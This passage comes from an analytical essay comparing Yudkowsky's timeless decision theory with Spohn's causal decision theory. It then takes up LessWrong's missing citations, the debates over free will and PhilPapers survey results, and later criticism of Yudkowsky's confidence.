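A timeless agent considers how good the world would be under each possible output of its own computation and returns the output with the best result. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters put in the million and Andy collects it. If the output is "both boxes", Andy gets $1,000. A causal decision theorist in Andy's place would imagine taking one box and finding it empty, but this would require the same computation to have two different outputs.

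By the same reasoning, a person with the gene can chew gum. If everyone who ran the same computation as him avoided gum, those with the gene would still have it, and more of the group would get abscesses.

This graph has the same shape as Spohn's, with one node leading to both the act and the prediction. The reasons for the two graphs are also more alike than Muehlhauser suggested. Spohn saw no reason why an agent who thinks about the causes of other people's acts can't also think about the causes of his own. Yudkowsky described a causal decision theorist named Bob who watches a thousand games and correctly infers from each player's choice what is in the box. When his own turn comes, Bob switches to a graph in which the choice has no causes. Yudkowsky asked why Bob thinks he is a special case.

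But Spohn's node represents a state of mind, which exists at a particular time and has physical effects, so it has to come before the prediction. Yudkowsky's node represents the output of a computation, which doesn't occur at any particular time. Even if Andy was undecided at 7 a.m. and had never heard of the boxes, it is enough that his copy runs the same computation. TDT therefore avoids the part of Spohn's account that Spohn himself thought weak.

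TDT has more trouble with a predictor that does not run a copy. Yudkowsky handled approximate predictions by drawing an arrow from the computation to the prediction, which he conceded was somewhat ad hoc. This difficulty matters for a version of the problem quoted in Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. The predictor in that version is a psychologist who has been wrong about one person in two hundred and who may work from a gene or from a study of the player's childhood. A childhood that shapes both the prediction and the decision is the sort of factor Eells drew, so Spohn's method recommends taking the extra $1,000 unless the player had somehow already decided. TDT gives a clear answer only once someone has settled whether studying a childhood counts as predicting a computation.

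Neither man had a complete algorithm. Yudkowsky stated the core of his procedure in words and put off the formal version because he wanted to add further steps. Spohn had a definite rule for problems with a single decision, but wrote that he did not know the general rule for agents who expect to make several decisions and thought nobody else did either.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

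The theories differ most clearly in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if I cooperate, and b the probability that he cooperates if I defect. The expected value of cooperating is 3a, and that of defecting is 4b + (1 − b) = 3b + 1. If the choices are independent, a equals b and defecting is better by 1. Cooperating is better only if a exceeds b by more than 1/3.

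Now let the players be two programs that run the same algorithm on the same information, with no causal link between them. TDT treats their choices as one output. The programs either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so they cooperate.

Spohn's 2012 graphs do not give this result. Neither program's decision causes the other's, so there is no common cause to produce a shadow arrow. It makes no difference if the same programmer wrote both. The programmer would then be a cause of both decisions, like the unknown factor in Eells's graph, but each program has access to its own decision, which screens off the programmer, so both programs defect.

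Spohn had another way of defending cooperation, the dependency equilibrium, which he introduced in a 2003 paper and developed further in 2007. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, the players choose independently and neither can gain by changing his choice alone. A dependency equilibrium allows their choices to be correlated. It is a joint probability distribution over both players' acts in which every act a player might take has the highest expected payoff for him, conditional on his taking it. Mutual cooperation qualifies if each player's defection would make the other's defection likely enough, and it is the best such equilibrium for both players. Mutual defection also qualifies, because the choices can still be independent.

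The definition therefore shows that cooperation is stable if the right correlation exists, but does not explain why two players should have it. Spohn tried to explain this by extending his treatment of Newcomb's problem. Wei Dai, who had proposed a decision theory related to TDT, commented under Muehlhauser's post that Spohn's theory looked very similar to Yudkowsky's but that Spohn couldn't give a good argument for cooperation. According to Dai, Spohn lacked the ideas that a decision is an algorithm and that two instances of one algorithm are logically correlated. The case of the two programs supports Dai, since only their shared algorithm connects them.

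TDT's advantage is smaller when the players merely resemble each other. Applying it then requires estimating how strongly their outputs correlate, and Yudkowsky gave no method in 2010 for assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations. Dependency equilibria don't provide one either, but they at least apply to players who think differently.

### The corrections to the post

Yudkowsky objected to the comparison on other grounds. He said that TDT does not artificially sever the decision from its causes. If an agent has observed its own algorithm but not yet its output, this knowledge should screen off whatever made it run that algorithm. He noted that this resembles what Eells and others had done to rescue evidential decision theory, except that their agents take both boxes.

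Muehlhauser replied that he remembered Yudkowsky talking about "severing" while explaining TDT at a whiteboard. He then checked a recording and found he had misremembered. Yudkowsky had said that CDT severs the graph and TDT screens off the information. Muehlhauser changed the post to read "severing (edit: or screening off)".

The corrected wording does not quite fit Spohn either. When he removes the decision node, he deletes the arrows into the act, but anything that influenced the decision still influences the prediction. Of the three similarities Muehlhauser listed, only the added node holds without qualification. The final calculations also differ, since Spohn compares acts in the smaller graph and Yudkowsky compares outputs of the computation. Muehlhauser withdrew his separate comparison with program equilibrium but never withdrew the claim about Spohn.

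Yudkowsky did acknowledge one forerunner, Hofstadter, who argued under the name "superrationality" that equally rational players in the same position will reason their way to the same choice and should therefore cooperate. This is much closer to TDT's treatment of the two programs than anything in Spohn's graphs, but it is informal. Yudkowsky added that finding people who favour cooperation but "can't quite formalize why" does not show that anyone had invented TDT before him. That description fits Hofstadter but not Spohn, who had published a formal theory and whom Yudkowsky's reply did not mention by name.

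### Later credit and the question of priority

The bibliography of Yudkowsky's 2010 paper does not include Spohn either. It does include a dissertation on Newcomb's problem from Spohn's university, but that dates from 2000, before Spohn presented his argument for taking only one box. Muehlhauser said that people had discussed TDT for years before he and another LessWrong member each came across Spohn in the summer of 2012. This suggests that Yudkowsky arrived independently at the ideas he shares with Spohn.

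Researchers in Yudkowsky's circle later credited Spohn. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper by Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, defends functional decision theory, the successor to TDT. It lists Spohn among those who had explored similar ideas, along with the philosophers Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. Barnett proposed a causal theory with a node for the agent's policy and compared it with Spohn's theory and functional decision theory, treating those two as separate theories. Barnett also asked where in time such a policy is located, and Spohn's and Yudkowsky's nodes differ on that same point.

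Spohn has priority over Yudkowsky for a causal theory that adds the agent's decision to the graph, makes it a common cause of act and prediction, and recommends taking one box without also recommending the wrong act in problems about genes. He first published it six years before the earliest account of TDT that Muehlhauser cited. He does not have priority for the node that represents a computation, or for cooperation between copies with no causal link. Both are central to TDT, so "previously discovered" is too strong. Muehlhauser could correctly have said that Spohn had published a closely related theory, which Yudkowsky would have had good reason to cite if he had known of it.

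## Missing citations and the charge of insularity

In April 2012, some months before he listed the precedents, Muehlhauser wrote that LessWrong's approach to rationality was basically that of mainstream cognitive science, with some additions, for instance about language. He wondered whether atheists and sceptics who knew the site only slightly thought this approach was fringe. If they did, he thought it would be fairly easy to show them otherwise.

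### A mainstream theory of rationality

Muehlhauser's main evidence was a handbook chapter by the psychologists Oaksford and Chater. On their account, believing in alien abduction is not irrational in itself, since it may fit a person's other beliefs. Someone convinced that everything is physical, however, may be irrational if she also believes in psychic powers. Logic studies whether beliefs are consistent with each other, and probability theory does the same for degrees of belief. Rational choice theory studies whether choices are consistent with beliefs and values. Oaksford and Chater meant the Bayesian versions of these theories, and Muehlhauser said the textbooks agree with them.

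This supports his view of LessWrong's method but offers little support for the site's conclusions because, as Oaksford and Chater themselves noted, a theory of consistency doesn't determine what anyone should believe. When one reader first discovered LessWrong, they would have found Oaksford and Chater's chapter completely mainstream, but they thought the site was wildly overconfident in holding that rational people must be atheists. Other readers named beliefs common on the site that aren't part of cognitive science, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and the case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them). The mainstream is also divided. One commenter pointed out that evolutionary psychologists dispute some of the research on biases that LessWrong relies on.

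In the comments on *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser recalled conversations with people who began by treating LessWrong's views as parochial and weird. He would describe the mainstream work behind each view they raised. After about five rounds they would seem embarrassed, deny having suggested this and ask him for something to read from outside LessWrong. He thought the impression of parochialism encouraged a false belief that LessWrong was a cult. The organizer of a local LessWrong meetup had a similar worry, because only some newcomers came back after hearing that the group took most of its ideas from one website.

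All of this evidence is anecdotal. Muehlhauser was a well-read advocate arguing face to face, and people can be embarrassed by losing an argument and still not change their minds. The organiser was guessing why newcomers stayed away.

Yudkowsky had once written that many of his ideas were surprisingly conventional and that he was less of a lonely iconoclast than he seemed: "maybe it's just the way I talk". A reader who had thought LessWrong parochial quoted this in reply to the April post and asked how he was supposed to have known. References would have shown him which ideas were conventional, but they would do less for someone who objected to the way Yudkowsky talked.

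### The dispute over free will

A commenter called Thrasymachus made that objection under the September list. He thought LessWrong seemed parochial because it treated its answers to hard questions as obvious and was uncharitable to opponents. In his view, academic support for the answers did not excuse this. His best example was LessWrong's page *free will*, which describes the problem as one of the easier ancient dilemmas and as "fully and completely dissolved" on the site. The page encourages readers to solve it themselves before looking at Yudkowsky's solution. The page still had this wording in May 2026.

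Philosophers have discussed compatibilism since at least David Hume in the eighteenth century, and many specialists reject it. Thrasymachus could find nothing on LessWrong that dealt with their objections. He thought LessWrong's members were confident either because compatibilism is so obvious that these specialists are wrong, or because the members knew too little to see why the problem was still open. He thought an outsider should find the second explanation much more plausible. Muehlhauser's list makes this objection harder to answer, because if Yudkowsky's conclusion is standard compatibilism, the specialists who reject it have already heard of it.

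One of LessWrong's defenders replied that he had worked out the answer in junior high school, and that nobody who disagreed had ever managed to describe free will without determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event. A libertarian commenter (in this debate, someone who thinks that people have free will and that determinism is false) then tried to describe it. The commenter argued that a computer program can consult a random number generator at one step and follow strict rules at all the others, and that perhaps a brain can too. Chance can even be useful. If two devices on an Ethernet network transmit at once and then wait the same fixed time, their transmissions will collide again, so each device waits a random time.

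The defender answered that a random number is useful only because of the fixed rules that use it, and that he still had not seen a description of free will. He had a point, since the Ethernet example shows that chance can help a system work, but not that it makes a choice more the chooser's own. The libertarian replied that determinism has the same problem, because it traces every choice back to causes from before the chooser was born.

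Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying he had explained why people feel they have free will. The libertarian replied that people would have this feeling whichever theory was true. That seems right, so explaining the feeling can't settle the question by itself.

### What philosophers told the surveys

Thrasymachus cited a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. The table gives the percentages of philosophers who accepted or leaned toward each answer in PhilPapers' 2009 *Preliminary Survey results* and 2020 *Survey Results*.

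| Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Free will: compatibilism | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Free will: libertarianism | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| Free will: there is none | 12.2% | 11.2% |
| Free will: other | 14.9% | 13.5% |
| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Newcomb's problem: one box | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Newcomb's problem: other | 47.4% | 30.8% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the 2020 survey covered a different population, let people choose more than one answer, and left out those who skipped a question or did not know the topic. On Newcomb's problem, that removed 714 of 1,785 people. Another part of PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives a like-for-like comparison for free will, in which compatibilism rose only slightly in eleven years, from 59.1% to 62.8%.

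Thrasymachus was thinking of specialists in the philosophy of action when he said that no question is decisively answered if about 40% of the experts disagree. In the whole 2009 sample, 26% preferred one of the two rivals to compatibilism, and the other 15% who did not favour compatibilism included people who were undecided or thought the question unclear. Even so, a quarter of the profession is a lot of dissent for a problem that is supposed to be completely dissolved. However, respondents said which view they favoured, not whether they thought the matter closed. Thrasymachus was fairly sure that no compatibilist thought the answer obvious, but he admitted he had no data.

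The defender asked why he should trust these philosophers when they also preferred two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Thrasymachus replied that most specialists in decision theory take two boxes too, and implied that the defender knew too little to overrule them. Another reply was that a mistake about one problem is no evidence about an unrelated one. That is too strong, but the defender was still assuming that taking two boxes is a mistake, which the experts dispute. The 2020 survey supports Thrasymachus's claim about specialists, who are further from LessWrong's view than other philosophers are. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post, 73% of 48 decision theorists took two boxes and 21% took one, a large gap despite the small sample. The defender had also argued that compatibilism is more likely to be true because faculty accept it more often than students do. By the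 same reasoning, the decision theorists' answer should count against taking one box.

He had better arguments against deferring to majorities. If nobody may call a question answered until everyone else does, nobody can be the first to do so. Another commenter replied that people only have to agree on the answer, and then anyone can correctly call the question settled. This removes the paradox but doesn't help someone who finds the right answer early and has good reason to be confident in it.

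The defender also suspected that people who make a career of discussing a question don't want the discussion to end, and he compared them to priests asked whether God exists. One answer was that decision theorists have plenty of other topics. Another was that, unlike priests, they probably didn't have firm convictions about their subject before studying it.

When asked for a better test than the majority of informed opinion, the defender proposed the majority of informed people who have an IQ above 130 and take one box. His opponent said this made the claim to have solved the problem parochial and therefore trivial, since anyone can solve anything by their own definition. I think the opponent was right, because a test that excludes people for disagreeing with LessWrong on one disputed question can't show whether LessWrong is right about another.

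### Holding many views at once

A commenter on the April post said that no single LessWrong position was all that parochial, but that taking them all seriously at the same time seemed weird. The 2009 survey shows how this can happen. In it, 72.8% of philosophers supported atheism, 56.5% physicalism about the mind and 59.1% compatibilism. If their answers had been independent, only about 24% would have held all three views, and about 5% would have held all three and also taken one box. The true figures are probably higher, because people who hold one of these views tend to hold others.

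The commenter who had matched most of Yudkowsky's conclusions to Dennett's naturalism applied the same reasoning to whether the views are true. A set of claims can't be more probable than its least probable member, and it is usually less so. Suppose someone gives each of five views a probability of 80%. If the views are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

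If the views are either all right or all wrong, it is 80%. The commenter said the answer depends on how tightly the views are connected and how much of the evidence bears on what they have in common.

There are many possibilities in between. Suppose naturalism has a probability of 0.8, and each of the five views has a probability of 0.95 if naturalism is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each view then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, as before. The probability that all five are true is

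0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.62

Many of the views in the Sequences seem to share such a core, though the commenter thought Yudkowsky's view of personal identity, like taking one box, might fall outside it. The 2020 survey offers some quantitative evidence of clustering. The strongest correlation between a philosopher's answer on free will and their answer to another main question was 0.5. But this only measures which beliefs philosophers hold together, not how much the truth of one view makes another more likely.

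A reader can think each of Yudkowsky's positions is probably right and still expect some of them to be wrong. References don't remove this difficulty, since each one usually supports a single position.

### Whether agreement with universities is a merit

Another objection to the April post was that Muehlhauser had shown something of little value. One commenter said that one of LessWrong's main problems was that it lacked a really useful way to separate truth from nonsense in what universities produce. According to the commenter, people there wanted an accurate picture of the world but took little interest in the biases and perverse incentives of the institutions they learned it from. The commenter asked what LessWrong was for if it merely agreed with those institutions.

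Another commenter cited the blogger Mencius Moldbug's claim that the ruling class's opinions follow Harvard's about a generation later. The commenter trusted Harvard on physics but not on economics, sociology or ethics, where they believed it had a conflict of interest. Someone else asked why anyone should think elite universities have the desire, money or power to spread their opinions in this way.

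Muehlhauser had a narrower purpose than the objection assumes. He was asking whether LessWrong had a credibility problem that references could fix, and showing that academics hold similar views can fix that even if academics are sometimes wrong. But the objection does show that agreement is limited as evidence. Where Yudkowsky was reporting textbook psychology, his agreement with the textbooks adds no evidence for it, because he got it from them. Agreement is more informative where he reached a conclusion without having read the earlier work, though he and the academics could still share the same mistaken assumptions.

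The objection would also be stronger if it included a way to tell which academic findings to distrust. Distrusting whole fields because of their incentives is crude, and LessWrong has incentives of its own. One reader of the April post thought Yudkowsky had built a fan club that reinforced his existing views and let him brush off criticism.

### The cost of missing references

One commenter on *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* said that an index of related work would help people work out which parts of the Sequences were original. Another replied that readers shouldn't have to work this out, and that leaving it to them was a little dishonest when the author's reputation benefited. A third told Yudkowsky that people who disagreed with him should not have to reinvent philosophy to criticise his essays. On free will, for example, someone who knows the word "compatibilism" can quickly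 find the standard objections to it, but the word does not appear on LessWrong's page about the problem.

Muehlhauser replied that many of Yudkowsky's posts do cite related work, and that leaving citations out is normal for blogs. The commenter who thought Yudkowsky had cited his sources fairly well said citing similar ideas he had not used would have been somewhat inappropriate. This argument is a good answer to a charge of plagiarism, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what others have said about the question.

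Muehlhauser was more critical in a separate discussion about whether the Singularity Institute should publish papers. He said that Yudkowsky's paper on building an AI to act on humanity's improved wishes had no citations, although philosophers had been discussing the same subject for centuries.

His opponent in that discussion thought that journals restrict what authors can say and often make them say it awkwardly, and knew of a case where publication had taken hundreds of hours over a year. Muehlhauser answered that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, but that the institute's researchers could go elsewhere if a journal wanted 30 hours of pointless revisions.

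He also thought papers reached people whom blog posts did not. Famous scientists receive several supposed unifications of quantum theory and relativity every month, so they use peer review to decide what to read. Writing a paper also pushes an author to be clearer and to connect the argument to existing research. As evidence that papers attract people, Muehlhauser named two who had come to work on existential risk through an article by Bostrom, and said he was still gathering data. This evidence is anecdotal, and it doesn't show how many others a blog post would have brought in.

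The opponent then suggested well-organised blog posts with citations, which would give readers the references without the delays of a journal. Muehlhauser said this took more effort than it seemed, and Yudkowsky found such work very difficult. This is a better excuse than the habits of bloggers, but it only excuses Yudkowsky, because somebody else could have added the references, as Muehlhauser eventually did.

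His list still does little about overconfidence, because most of the works on it agree with Yudkowsky. On free will, it gives no reference for compatibilism or any of its critics. The metaethics entry is more useful here because it cites Sobel's objections. References to opponents would at least have shown readers that a dispute existed and where to find the other side.

### Criticism after 2012

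People kept linking to the list in later arguments. It came up in 2014 in a discussion of why someone's friends had warned them that LessWrong was a cult, and in 2015 when people discussed whether LessWrong should go into mainstream academia. Commenters also linked to it in 2021, in a discussion of blind spots among rationalists and effective altruists, and in 2023, under a post urging people to read the Sequences.

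In 2023 a philosophy undergraduate argued in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that Yudkowsky was frequently, confidently and egregiously wrong. The student still thought him worth reading for his ideas, but wanted people to stop forming opinions on disputed subjects from his writing alone. The essay's main examples were philosophical zombies, decision theory and animal consciousness. One commenter thought that three examples from a long career were cherry-picked and fell far short of showing that he was frequently wrong. Another replied that these were some of the subjects he was best known for. Both points are fair, and nobody had counted how often he was right.

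In the zombie example, Yudkowsky did cite a source. Some philosophers argue that if zombies (physical duplicates of people that lack consciousness) are possible, then consciousness is not physical. Yudkowsky wrote that the standard name for this conclusion was epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no physical effects, and referred readers to an encyclopedia entry. But according to that entry, people who accept the possibility of zombies need not be epiphenomenalists. David Chalmers, the philosopher best known for the zombie argument, had said the same in a comment under Yudkowsky's original post.

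Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant that these philosophers openly call themselves epiphenomenalists. He argued that a zombie behaves just as we do and has all the physical causes of that behaviour, so whatever it lacks can't be what makes us talk about consciousness. He thought philosophers who deny this are confused about their own thought experiment. He may be right, but this is an argument for a disputed conclusion, which he had presented as standard terminology. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken, but thought the error was subtle, since many philosophers believe that zombies lead to epiphenomenalism given some plausible further assumptions.

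Yudkowsky refused to answer the rest of the essay in detail because it attacked him personally before presenting its evidence. On decision theory, the student relied mostly on professional philosophers' objections to functional decision theory. The same commenter replied that a leading philosophy journal had published a defence of the theory, so it was far from a crank idea.

Animal consciousness is the best of the three examples of insularity. In a debate on Facebook, Yudkowsky said that pigs are almost certainly not conscious, because he thought consciousness requires a mind that can reflect on itself. When someone pointed out that most experts disagreed, he asked how the experts thought they knew, and guessed they would say that a brain area active in sad humans also exists in pigs. The student took this as an admission that Yudkowsky had not read their arguments. One paper the student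 cited compares much more than a single brain area, including the behaviour that goes with each emotion and the way animals respond to addictive drugs.

The commenter with the doctorate thought Yudkowsky far too confident here as well, but said his position had some academic support. The philosopher Peter Carruthers had defended a similar view of animals for years, on the grounds that they can't think about their own thoughts, but he later changed his mind.
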